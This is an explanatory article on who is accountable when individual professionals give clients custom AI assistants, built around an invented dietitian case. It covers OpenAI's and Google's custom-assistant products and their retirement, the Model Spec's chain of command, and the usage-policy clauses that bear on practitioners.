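# Accountability when individual professionals deploy custom AI assistants to vulnerable clients

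## What these assistants are and who stands behind them

A custom assistant is a large general-purpose AI model that somebody has given a fixed job through written instructions, reference files and a choice of tools, without retraining it. The model is called a foundation model, and the company that trains it and sets the rules for its use is called a lab. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Making a custom assistant takes no programming, so a dietitian, therapist, tutor, coach or lawyer who works alone can write a page of instructions in an afternoon and give clients the assistant the same day. Below, "practitioner" means an individual professional or very small practice that makes a custom assistant for clients, and "client" means the person who talks to it (labs usually write "user").

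Some clients are vulnerable because their age, an illness, a crisis or their dependence on the practitioner makes a bad answer more likely to hurt them or harder for them to recognise. No single party produces a bad answer alone. The lab trains the model, a platform (a service where people configure, host or list such assistants) runs it, the practitioner writes the instructions, and the client types the question.

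The running example is an invented case. A dietitian in solo practice makes a meal-planning assistant and gives it to 60 clients. One client has a history of an eating disorder and has told neither the dietitian nor the assistant. The example does not specify whether the dietitian ever asked. When this client asks for a meal plan, the assistant advises restricting food. The same advice might be unremarkable for many of the other 59 clients.

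### How a practitioner makes one

The custom GPT, OpenAI's version inside ChatGPT, is the easiest to describe because OpenAI documents each step in *Creating and editing GPTs*. The builder can describe the assistant to ChatGPT, which drafts the configuration, or fill in the fields directly. Clients see the name, a short description and a few example prompts. The instructions set out what the assistant should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid, and ChatGPT applies them to every conversation. Standing instructions like these are called a system prompt. The model reads them before the client's messages, and they rank below the lab's own rules.

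Next, the builder uploads up to 20 reference files of up to 512 MB each. OpenAI advises builders to keep rules in the instructions and use the files only as source material. The builder then switches on tools, such as web search, image generation, data analysis or a connection to an outside service. Finally, the builder tries a few questions in a preview pane and saves the assistant.

The dietitian might write a page of instructions telling the model to plan meals for adults, follow her handouts, keep an encouraging tone and send medical questions back to her. These instructions are sensible, but they don't mention eating disorders, and none of the steps above would prompt her to address them.

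She gives clients the assistant by sharing a link or listing it in a public store. Participants in the OpenAI forum thread *Share CustomGPTs to "user"* found no way to limit a custom GPT to named people outside the builder's own workspace. One suggested instructing it to refuse anyone who did not type a secret word. Without such a check, a link meant for 60 clients also works for anyone they forward it to.

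A practitioner can also build an assistant, or pay someone to build one, through a lab's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to the model and receive replies. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that GPTs are no-code assistants that run inside ChatGPT, while API assistants run inside someone else's website or service. The bigger difference for accountability is whether the practitioner can see the conversations. OpenAI does not let builders view users' conversations with their GPTs, but API messages pass through the developer's own software, which can store them. So with a custom GPT, the dietitian learns of the advice to restrict food only if the client shows it to her.

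Custom GPTs also start every conversation without saved memory or access to earlier chats. If the client had mentioned the eating disorder to the assistant on Monday, a new conversation on Thursday would begin without that information.

The builder also does not control which model answers. She can recommend one, but clients may switch if others are available to them, and when OpenAI retires a model, ChatGPT moves the GPT to a similar current one. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT but kept them available through the API. If a dietitian had carefully tested her assistant on GPT-4o in January, by March her clients would have been using a model those tests did not cover. API customers get more warning, because OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for API models and emails affected customers.

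White-label resellers sit between the two routes, with tools that let a practitioner offer an assistant under her own brand without writing code. One such vendor, Pickaxe, markets its product to people leaving custom GPTs as a branded tool for their "own audience", and its examples include paid coaching products. On Product Hunt, a site where makers list new software, the makers of ShareGPT suggested specialised health or law GPTs "for your clients or patients" and promised that setting one up takes less time than listening to a song.

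### The rise and retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI first let outsiders extend ChatGPT in a 2023 test of plugins, add-ons that connected it to other services and required a developer to build. It launched custom GPTs in November 2023, opened the GPT Store in January 2024, and shut down plugins that spring. Some developers objected, and one quoted by Gizmodo considered plugins "superior to Custom GPTs". The plugin store had just over 1,000 items, while the GPT Store already had hundreds of thousands. Much of that gap is probably because people can build custom GPTs without programming.

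OpenAI reversed course on custom GPTs in 2026. On 22 April it introduced workspace agents, which run multi-step tasks for organisations, and called them "an evolution of GPTs", as Javi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Deprecating Custom GPTs. Here's the Migration Path*, written for the vendor FormWise. By 18 August, nobody on a personal account (Free, Go, Plus or Pro) could create or publish a new GPT. A participant in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* quoted this rule from OpenAI's help pages that day. On 11 September OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs altogether and replace them with a new product called plugins, a name it had used before.

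The retirement date is 11 December 2026 on all plans, according to Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026), which compiled OpenAI's scattered notices plan by plan. The exceptions are these:

- **Enterprise.** Creation of new GPTs ended on 26 October in the affected workspaces. Customers with an approved deferral keep existing GPTs until February 2027, as do workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. OpenAI first gave 11 February for both groups. Michael MacLennan, who checked OpenAI's pages on 4 December for Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, found 28 February, so the date has probably moved.
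- **Business and Edu.** Digital Matters found no separate cutoff for creating GPTs on Business plans as of late September. OpenAI tells Edu customers to follow the notice in their own workspace.

A custom GPT's retirement timetable depends on the plan on which it was built. OpenAI warns in its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* that a public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's timetable, even for people who open it from a free account.

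Komando (2026) pointed out in *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* that only the builder can convert a GPT into a plugin. The people who rely on it have to wait to hear from the builder. The plugin keeps the GPT's instructions, reference files and connected apps, but not its custom connections to outside services, choice of model or sharing settings, and it starts out private. If the dietitian's assistant is a custom GPT on a personal plan, the link her 60 clients use will not work from 11 December, even if she has converted the assistant by then.

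It is unclear how she would reach her clients after the transition. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes sharing among members of the same workspace, and her clients do not belong to hers. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, the company also limits skills, the part of a plugin that carries written instructions, to eligible Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu users, although the transition covers every plan. She could apply for a public listing, for which OpenAI requires a verified identity and a review, or move to another platform or a reseller.

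A custom GPT was separate, with its own name at the top of the chat. In the new format, ChatGPT automatically uses an installed plugin whenever the plugin seems relevant to the request. A client who asks about dinner may not notice whether the dietitian's instructions shaped the answer.

Google is making nearly the same change. Gems, its counterpart to custom GPTs, became read-only on personal accounts on 17 November 2026 and disappear on 17 December (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*). Their replacement, Skills, accepts attached files and lets the maker share a skill with permission to view or edit. Gems received from other people are inactive until the recipient reviews and accepts them. Business customers keep Gems until at least 1 March 2027 and education customers until at least 1 June. MacLennan found nothing due for retirement on Microsoft's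 Copilot or Anthropic's Claude, both of which now also accept skill files. The product names will date quickly, but all four companies now use much the same format, a file of instructions with accompanying reference material.

### How many practitioners do this

Nobody seems to have published a count of professionals who give custom assistants to their clients. The 2024 store figure covers GPTs of every kind and excludes those shared only by link, which is how a dietitian with 60 clients would most likely share one. The profile that OpenAI may ask public builders to complete can include a name, a website and social accounts, but the listed items don't include a profession, so even OpenAI might struggle to produce the number.

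Surveys of AI use in a profession do not show how many practitioners give assistants to clients. They would count a therapist who drafts letters in ChatGPT and reads them before sending as an AI user, along with one who gives patients an assistant and never sees what it writes. The remaining evidence is indirect. Several vendors advertise to coaches and to people with patients, so some demand exists, but the advertising does not show whether thousands of practitioners use these products or hundreds of thousands.

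### The layers

AI labs' documents use the word "operator" for whoever configures a model for others to use. In this setting, the operator is usually the practitioner, who is between the companies that supply the technology and the clients who use it.

| Layer | Supplies | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The foundation model | Training, rules of use, when a model retires | Traffic to its model, within its data terms |
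| Platform | Hosting, accounts, sharing, a directory | Who may build, share and list; which models are on offer | Stored conversations, within its data terms |
| White-label reseller, if any | A branded front end, often billing | Log-ins, what the software records | Whatever its software records |
| Practitioner | Instructions, files, choice of tools | The wording, who first gets access, when to withdraw it | Her own tests; clients' chats only if the product allows it |
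| Client | Questions and personal facts | What to disclose, whether to follow the advice | The answers, but not normally the instructions |
| Affected third parties | Nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing |

One company can fill two rows, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, where it is both lab and platform. If a reseller stands between the lab and the dietitian, the lab may never know about the dietitian. Tools can add further parties. When a custom GPT calls an outside service, it may send that service relevant parts of what the client typed, and OpenAI neither audits nor controls what happens to them. The last row is for people such as a client's child who eats from the same meal plan and has never heard of the assistant.

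The columns matter most when compared. In the dietitian's case, the client is in danger because they have had an eating disorder and the assistant has just advised them to restrict food. The platform has a record of the advice but was never told about the eating disorder. The dietitian knows neither fact, although she is the only party trained to recognize the danger of the two together. The client knows both, but an eating disorder can make advice to eat less look like good advice.

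### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue over a case like this often shift between senses of the word, which can make a disagreement look deeper than it is or hide one.

One sense is causal, and the test is whether the harm would still have happened without a party's contribution. If the dietitian had not handed out the assistant, the client would not have received that plan from it, though the client might have asked ordinary ChatGPT and got something similar. The conversation might also have gone differently if the lab had trained the model to ask about a person's history before suggesting restriction, or if the client had disclosed the illness. All three are causes, but hardly anyone would blame the client for keeping a painful history private, so causation does little more than identify candidates for accountability.

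A duty to prevent the harm is a separate matter. It can come from a profession, a statute or a contract, and a person can breach it even if no harm results. If a competent dietitian should have planned for eating disorders before giving 60 people a diet tool, then this dietitian breached that duty to all 60, even though only one was harmed.

The client, a professional board or a court may then ask for an explanation of what happened, which requires records. The client will turn first to the dietitian, whose name is on the assistant, but if it was a custom GPT, she has no transcript. The client has one in the chat history, and the platform may have one on its servers.

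The party that pays for the harm may have done nothing wrong. An insurer pays because it sold a policy, and a company may pay because it signed an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Conversely, a lab whose model produced the harmful response may pay nothing if its terms shift the loss to the practitioner and a court upholds them.

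## How the model ranks the lab's, the practitioner's and the client's instructions

The lab's rules, the practitioner's system prompt and the client's request are usually compatible. When they conflict, the model follows an order of priority set by the lab.

OpenAI (2025) publishes its ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command, in the Model Spec, a document on how it wants its models to behave. The first version came out in 2024 and the latest on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post comparing the latest version with its predecessor, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the October 2025 wording is still a good guide to how it works.

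### The levels of authority

Every instruction has a level, and when instructions conflict, the one at the higher level takes precedence. OpenAI names five levels and adds a bottom category for material with no authority.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override them | In the dietitian's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | A ban on detailed steps for activities that could hurt people |
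| System | OpenAI, through the Spec, its policies or a message to the model | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the client's age |
| Developer | The builder's instructions, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the builder can also change the defaults | "Plan meals for adults" |
| User | The client's messages, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the builder; the client can also change the defaults, but only explicitly | "Give me a week of dinners"; the default of answering objectively |
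| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as tone | Anyone, even by implication | A neutral tone, until the dietitian asks for a cheerful one |
| No authority | Attached files, quoted text, results from tools, the model's own earlier replies | Does not apply | The dietitian's handouts, unless her instructions tell the model to follow them |

OpenAI mostly uses "developer" to mean a customer of its API, but it also uses the word for people who build custom GPTs. A dietitian who builds one therefore counts as a developer, even if she has never written code, and her instructions rank one level above her clients'. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the developer's instructions, and that developers and users may want different things.

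If the dietitian buys the assistant through a white-label reseller, the reseller is the API customer, and its software labels each piece of text that goes to the model. If the software sends the dietitian's instructions as a developer message, they outrank whatever the client types. If it puts them in a user message, they have the same rank as the client's messages, and the client can replace them with a later message. The dietitian would have to ask the reseller which method it uses.

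### How the model settles a conflict

The model first collects every instruction that might apply, from the Spec and from the messages in the conversation. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. It follows the rest. OpenAI asks the model to respect the intent behind a higher instruction as well as its wording, so the model may drop a request that conflicts with that intent even if no written rule forbids it.

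OpenAI uses a maths tutor to illustrate a conflict between a developer's instructions and a user's. The developer has told the assistant to give a 9th-grade student hints and never the full solution. The student asks it to ignore that and solve a problem about the dimensions of a garden. In OpenAI's approved answer, the assistant offers to work through the problem together and asks the student for the first equation. The student's request is clear and harmless, but the assistant follows the developer's rule because it ranks higher.

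In another example, a recipe app's developer gives the assistant a single sentence of instructions, to provide recipes and culinary advice. If a user asks for the latest sports news, OpenAI wants the assistant to decline and steer the conversation back to cooking, although the developer never mentioned sports.

A practitioner who describes a narrow job restricts the assistant more than she may realise. Suppose a client tells a meal-planning assistant that they have been making themselves sick after dinner. A model that took "meal planning" literally might treat this as off-topic. OpenAI would presumably call that an error, since it promises people easy access to safety-critical information in ChatGPT. But the practitioner could leave less to interpretation by saying in the system prompt what the assistant should do when a client mentions vomiting or bingeing.

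### What changed after October 2025

The five-level order dates from September 2025. Until then the top two levels had equal authority, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI has revised other parts of the document three times since October 2025.

In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which matter most to tutors. With these users, the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or help conceal harm, and when it detects a credible risk, it should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The August 2026 revision clarified how the model should respond to false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about its capabilities and limits.

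In a larger revision in October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This gives a model some reason to behave as a careful dietitian would, even when the system prompt doesn't tell it to. But OpenAI added its guidance on social norms as a default, so another instruction may override it.

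Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's new description of the purpose of root rules puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. He thought this was a bad change, but noted that most of the key elements appear in both versions. The shift is in the wrong direction for a client with an eating disorder, though a change of emphasis in an introduction may have little effect on what the model does.

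### What a practitioner can and cannot change

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the spec's rules into defaults and hard rules, which are those at root and system level. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions and cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the chain of command. A practitioner cannot remove them however she words her prompt.

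In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. A therapist or coach can give an assistant a warm personality and ask it to check in on a client's goals, but cannot legitimately instruct it to present itself as the only one who understands the client.

The practitioner can decide almost everything else, including the assistant's tone, format, persona and range of topics, and whether it promotes her services over a competitor's. OpenAI prefers to make as many of its own rules as possible guidelines, which context alone can override.

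User-level defaults, which include truthfulness and objectivity, are harder to override because OpenAI wants them to change only when somebody explicitly asks. The October 2026 version added that the model should not infer a preferred viewpoint from what people seem to want to hear. A request for an "encouraging tone" should therefore change how the assistant phrases a doubt about a diet, but not whether it raises the doubt. "Always present low-carbohydrate diets as the best option" is an explicit instruction to take a side. Clients would hear only that side and, without seeing the instructions, might mistake it for the model's neutral assessment.

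A practitioner can also weaken a protection with an instruction she wrote for convenience. "Keep answers under 100 words" leaves little room for caveats. "Don't repeat disclaimers" is reasonable when the assistant keeps telling clients to consult a professional, since a professional gave them the assistant, but the model may also drop the one warning that matters. If the assistant can send emails or make bookings, "don't keep asking me to confirm" removes a check on actions that are hard to undo. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its guidance on such side effects from root to user level, making it a default that people can override, although Mowshowitz relayed an assessment that the change makes no functional difference.

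It is not entirely clear how far these powers extend inside ChatGPT. OpenAI promises that customisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above guideline level, but only encourages API developers to do the same. This promise appears alongside its "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz found unchanged in October 2026. If a custom GPT counts as customisation, the dietitian could not switch off objectivity there, though the same instruction might work through the API. Yet the Spec counts GPT builders as developers and allows developers to override user-level defaults. The promise may cover only changes that OpenAI and users make, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

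### Would an open market correct a bad assistant?

OpenAI says it allows developers so much latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market". If a shopping assistant refuses to answer ordinary questions, customers go to another shop, and the developer loosens the rules or loses money.

This works when people choose the product, notice what is wrong with it and can leave easily. A client whose clinician has assigned the assistant may be able to do none of these. A dietitian's client, for example, chose the dietitian but did not choose the assistant. The client normally cannot read the system prompt, so a restriction looks like a limit of the technology. Dropping the assistant may feel like disobeying the dietitian, and finding another dietitian could mean joining a new waiting list and retelling a painful history.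 If the dietitian has 60 clients and the assistant has no public reviews, hardly anyone outside the practice would learn that the assistant was poor. A pupil whose tutor makes the assistant part of the homework has even less choice.

The argument has some merit, though. A client can open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab, and OpenAI itself notes that users can always turn to its consumer products. An assistant that refuses too much will probably lose users this way, even if no client complains to the dietitian. But those clients lose whatever safeguards she wrote, and she may not know that they have left.

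A larger difficulty is that OpenAI's reason concerns developers who are too restrictive, while the danger in the dietitian's case comes from an assistant that is too permissive. Competition may not correct this, because someone with an eating disorder may prefer the assistant that writes the 800-calorie plan to the one that asks questions first. Being free to leave does little to protect such clients, so their protection has to come from the hard rules, the model's judgement or the practitioner's own instructions.

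### An 800-calorie request, step by step

Suppose the dietitian has written this system prompt:

> You are the meal-planning assistant for clients of my dietetics practice. All clients are adults. Plan meals that fit the calorie target the client gives you, and follow the attached handouts. Be warm and encouraging, and don't lecture. If a client has a medical question, tell them to email me.

The prompt is decent for most of her 60 clients, and the sentence about handouts is better than she may realize. The Spec gives attached files no authority by default, so the model would otherwise treat a handout's warning against very low targets as information, not as an instruction. Telling the model to follow the handouts gives them her authority. Whether this helps depends on what she wrote in them, and in this example they cover recipes and portion sizes.

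The client with the undisclosed eating disorder now asks for a seven-day plan at 800 calories a day.

The dietitian's instructions don't conflict with the client's, because she told the model to plan to the client's target and the client has named one. The ranking between developer and user applies only to conflicts, so it doesn't protect the client here as it protected the maths pupil from a ready-made solution. Only OpenAI's own rules and the model's reading of the situation could stop it from writing the plan.

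The closest of OpenAI's root rules may be the ban on detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants the model to give neutral facts without the detail that would increase the risk. An 800-calorie plan has both kinds of use, since doctors prescribe diets in this range to some patients under supervision, but the same diet could push someone with a history of anorexia into a relapse. However, OpenAI illustrates the rule with explosives, pathogens and methamphetamine, so it is not clear that the rule covers a week of low-calorie meals. OpenAI also has rules on self-harm, with examples of how to respond to people in distress, but this client has shown no distress.

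The model still has to interpret the instructions, and the Spec gives it reasons both to write the plan and to refer the client to the dietitian. The model should assume that the user resembles an average, reasonable person with good intentions, and it should avoid unnecessary clarifying questions, so it might simply write the plan. But it should also consider what the dietitian would have wanted in a case she didn't foresee. She asked it to refer medical questions to her, and a practising dietitian would almost certainly treat an unsupervised 800-calorie diet as a medical question. OpenAI also lets the model push back politely when a request appears to be against the person's interests, while respecting the person's final decision.

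The better response under the Spec is probably to withhold the plan, explain briefly that an intake this low needs supervision, ask whether the dietitian set the target, and tell the client to email her. The assistant could offer ordinary meal ideas in the meantime. Another model, or the same one on another day, might give a short warning and then all seven days of meals, and the Spec could also support that response.

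The October 2026 version, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, tells the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. This is a sensible balance between warning and respect for most adults, but it fits this client badly because the client's decision may be a result of the illness.

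Small changes to the facts alter the result:

- **The client writes, "My dietitian approved this."** The model cannot check. The August 2026 guidance on unsupported premises is relevant, but so is the instruction to assume good intentions, and the claim is plausible because the dietitian did hand out the assistant.
- **The client mentions treatment for anorexia two years ago.** The case for refusing becomes much stronger, since the model can now see the fact that makes the plan dangerous. If the client said it in an earlier conversation with a custom GPT, the model will not have it.
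- **A client's 15-year-old child uses the link.** The prompt describes everyone as an adult, which is now false. OpenAI's rules for teenagers outrank the prompt, but they help only if something reveals the child's age.
- **The dietitian adds, "If anyone asks for less than 1,500 calories a day, don't write a plan. Tell them I need to speak to them first."** Now she and the client disagree, and her rule wins, as it did in the tutoring example. The figure is invented, and she would choose one to suit her clients.
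- **The dietitian adds, "Clients have agreed their targets with me, so don't question them."** She may have written this after complaints about nagging. It tells the model that a professional has already done the check, which makes the warning look redundant.

The last two additions are each about a line long and take the same effort to write. The dietitian cannot tell from the chain of command which of them she needs.

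### Why a system prompt is a request

A program could enforce a calorie floor by adding up the calories in each draft plan and blocking any under 1,500 before the client saw it. The sentence in the system prompt instead relies on the model, which reads it with the rest of the conversation and is likely to comply because of its training. The model also has to recognise that the rule applies. If the client asks for "something really light, like soup twice a day", the request contains no number, so the model has to work out that the total would fall below the floor.

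OpenAI does not promise that its models follow the Spec. Newsroom America reported the company's acknowledgement in October 2026 that they do not yet fully reflect it, and the Spec carried nearly the same sentence a year earlier. OpenAI generally writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. In the March 2026 post OpenAI explained why they fall short:

- Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec.
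- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug.
- No training process covers every situation that comes up in real use.
- A model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently somewhere new.

The last two should worry a small practice most. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained its model on the combination of a dietitian's own handouts, her phrasing and one client's concealed history. The model has to generalise to that combination, and the dietitian has to hope it does so correctly.

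With its March post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals to measure compliance. This set of test scenarios is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, and OpenAI charted how successive models did on each section. It interprets the results as real and broad improvement, with a small part of the gain due to judging older models against newer rules. The results are useful evidence of the overall trend, but much weaker evidence of how reliably a model will follow a particular prompt. A few examples per rule cannot show whether a model will keep to a calorie floor 99 times in 100 or 90. If a practice has 60 clients who each ask for a plan every week, that is the difference between about one lapse every two weeks and six a week.

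When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI notes that the user may not know this has happened or which parts remain. A client might mention an eating disorder in the first week of a two-month conversation and later ask for lunch ideas. If the software doesn't treat the earlier message as relevant to that request, the model answers without it, while the client reasonably assumes that the assistant remembers.

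The model may also change partway through a conversation, which can help or hurt the client. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, as the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. In 2025 it was already routing sensitive parts of some ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models that handled them better.

Settings can also change by accident. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company unintentionally reduced how much GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its "extended" setting in January 2026 and restored the earlier level on 4 February. A practitioner whose assistant became less careful that month would have had no reason to suspect anything but her own prompt.

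The practitioner can reduce the uncertainty by making the same risky request many times, in different words and both at the start and late in long conversations, and counting how often the model follows her rule. She has to repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change, and she may not know when they do.

### Obedience and accountability

The chain of command determines whose instruction the model should follow but not who must answer for the result, and OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise. OpenAI says the Spec covers the model and not the entire product, with usage policies, monitoring and enforcement as separate layers. It also treats some harmful uses of permissible answers as human misuse, which it handles through its contractual rules.

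Rank still matters to responsibility because it shows what each party could have controlled. The dietitian's instructions outrank her client's, so she could have set a calorie floor that the client had no authority to remove. Leaving it out doesn't prove she was at fault, especially if nobody told her how these instructions work. OpenAI could have set a rule about very low-calorie diets that neither of them could override.

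An investigator can also use the Spec to work out what went wrong, if someone has kept the conversation and the version of the prompt in use. OpenAI publishes it partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If the dietitian had set a floor and the model ignored it, the failure lies in the model's training or in the software around it. If the model followed her instruction not to question targets, her wording contributed, and so did OpenAI's decision to let a developer give that instruction. With the original prompt, the model might have written the plan that harmed the client while following everyone's instructions and breaking no clear rule.

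## What the terms and usage policies make the practitioner responsible for

The chain of command does not specify who is responsible for a harmful meal plan. OpenAI and Anthropic address this in contracts that a practitioner accepts by using their products. Both companies rewrote parts of those contracts in autumn 2026.

The contract that applies depends on how the dietitian built the assistant. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover personal ChatGPT accounts and incorporate two other documents. The *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular features and take precedence in a conflict. The *Usage policies* (2026) list what people may not do with the models. Residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK accept a separate version of the Terms of Use.

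If she builds through the API, she accepts OpenAI's Services Agreement instead of the Terms of Use. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, the current agreement covers the API, ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT for Clinicians, but generally not services for individuals.

A client who opens the dietitian's custom GPT also accepts OpenAI's terms. OpenAI therefore has a separate contract with each of them, but the dietitian and the client may have no written agreement with each other about the assistant.

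### What "solely responsible" settles

OpenAI holds anyone who builds a GPT "solely responsible", as between the builder and OpenAI, for the GPT's instructions, files, settings and connections to outside services, and for any output based on them. The builder must also make sure that the GPT complies with the usage policies and that anything she publishes about it is accurate.

The clause's first five words limit it to the relationship between the dietitian and OpenAI. Two flatmates who have both signed a lease can agree that one of them will pay all the rent, but the landlord, who never agreed to this, can still ask either of them for the money. If a client's claim costs the dietitian money, the clause makes it hard for her to recover any of it from OpenAI by arguing that the model wrote the plan. It does not decide whether the client can sue OpenAI, whether a professional board will discipline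 the dietitian, or whose mistake caused the harm.

The client has also agreed to OpenAI's terms, which make each account holder responsible for their input and the output they receive. Account holders must evaluate the output before using it, and they accept that they use it at their "sole risk". The dietitian and the client have therefore both accepted responsibility to OpenAI for the same 800-calorie plan. Their promises don't conflict, because each applies only between OpenAI and the person who made it. But the client's eating disorder may prevent them from judging the plan they promised to evaluate, and the dietitian can't see it.

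It is less clear which output is "based on" the dietitian's material. On a broad reading, she is responsible to OpenAI for everything the assistant writes, because her instructions apply to all of it. On a narrower reading, she is responsible for a recipe from her handouts but not for an 800-calorie plan that the model composed from its training. OpenAI would presumably argue for the broad reading, and could point out that she told the model to write plans for whatever calorie target the client gave.

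This clause will matter less once most custom GPTs are gone. The Service Terms have sections on apps and on financial plugins, but none on the ordinary plugins that replace GPTs. If a plugin connects to an app, the app comes under separate developer terms, which incorporate OpenAI's usage policies. If a plugin contains only instructions and files, only the general rule in the Terms of Use may apply. Read literally, that rule would make the client responsible to OpenAI for the meal plan, because it would appear in the client's account, and the dietitian responsible only for what she wrote. OpenAI probably did not intend that result.

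OpenAI also states in the Service Terms that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. This statement of intent falls short of a ban. The next sentence makes users responsible for obeying the law in any medical or healthcare use, so OpenAI evidently expects some of them to use the services that way. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users should verify the information and apply their own professional judgement to decisions about a patient, without relying mainly on the output. These conditions suit a clinician who reads the answer before acting on it, but they do not fit a client who reads a meal plan alone.

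### OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, nobody could use its services to give individual advice in a field that needs a licence, with law and medicine as the examples, unless a licensed professional played an appropriate part. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that the October 2025 reissue of the policies changed mainly the wording, and that ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. Some people took the reissue for a new ban on ChatGPT giving such advice, but PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* cited archived screenshots from March 2025 that already contained the restriction.

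The version in force since 20 November 2026 is clearer about whom it restricts. OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence unless, as before, a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A practitioner who gives clients an assistant is offering a tool, while someone who asks ChatGPT about their own medication is not.

OpenAI also dropped the legal and medical examples, so the rule covers dietetic advice only if giving it requires a licence where the dietitian practises. In some US states, people can give nutrition advice without one. Life coaches and private tutors seldom need a licence, so the rule will rarely apply to them, although their clients can be just as vulnerable as a dietitian's.

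A practitioner could easily miss the change because OpenAI's own summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not mention licensed advice by name. The nearest item is a clarification of "requirements for high-stakes uses".

#### Does configuring the assistant count as involvement?

OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", so it is unclear whether the dietitian would meet that standard by holding a licence, writing the instructions herself, uploading her own handouts and testing the assistant before giving it to clients.

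She can reasonably argue that this is enough, because the rule is about building and offering tools, and a licensed professional did both. OpenAI can explicitly require someone to check individual cases when it wants that. Elsewhere, the same policy bars automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine "without human review", but it uses a looser word for licensed advice.

Applying general knowledge to one person takes professional judgement, which is a large part of why some advice needs a licence. When a client uses a custom GPT, the model tailors the advice and the dietitian never sees the result. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, took a strict view of the October 2025 wording and advised organisations to make clear that all professional recommendations require oversight by a licensed professional. A law firm has good reason to advise caution, so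 this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would enforce.

Configuring the assistant probably counts as some involvement, but what is "appropriate" should depend on the clients and on what the assistant does. Her position would be much stronger if she also asked clients about eating disorders before giving them the link, read a sample of conversations where the product allowed it, and answered quickly when the assistant referred someone to her. If she has never taken a client's history or seen a conversation, it is hard to say she is involved in that client's advice.

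The rule on human review could also apply if the assistant takes actions as well as replying to messages. OpenAI defines high-stakes actions to include any step that materially affects a person's safety. An assistant that lowers the calorie target in a client's tracking app without asking anyone might qualify. An ordinary chat reply is less likely to count as an automated action, though OpenAI's wording is open to interpretation.

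#### Claiming credentials for the AI

Since November, builders have also been prohibited from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials or authorisation. Many people begin a system prompt with something like "You are a registered dietitian with 20 years' experience" because they expect better answers. If the assistant repeats this to a client, the practitioner has probably broken the rule. "You help the clients of a registered dietitian" would give the model much the same context and be true.

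### Anthropic's rule on review before delivery

Anthropic is more specific about what the professional has to do. The current version of its *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, including those to its requirements for high-risk uses in areas like health and finance.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to meaningfully review what it calls high-risk AI recommendations before they reach anyone who might rely on them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, enough training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The person who receives the advice must be told clearly that AI helped produce it.

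The medical category covers diagnosing a condition, recommending or adjusting a treatment, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results to create a treatment plan, including for mental health. A therapist's assistant can easily fall into this category. A separate legal category covers a lawyer's assistant when it advises a client on a specific matter or prepares a document for them to sign. The education category covers admissions, decisive exams, professional licences and misconduct, so it excludes ordinary tutoring. Most coaching falls outside these categories unless the assistant starts assessing or treating a mental health condition.

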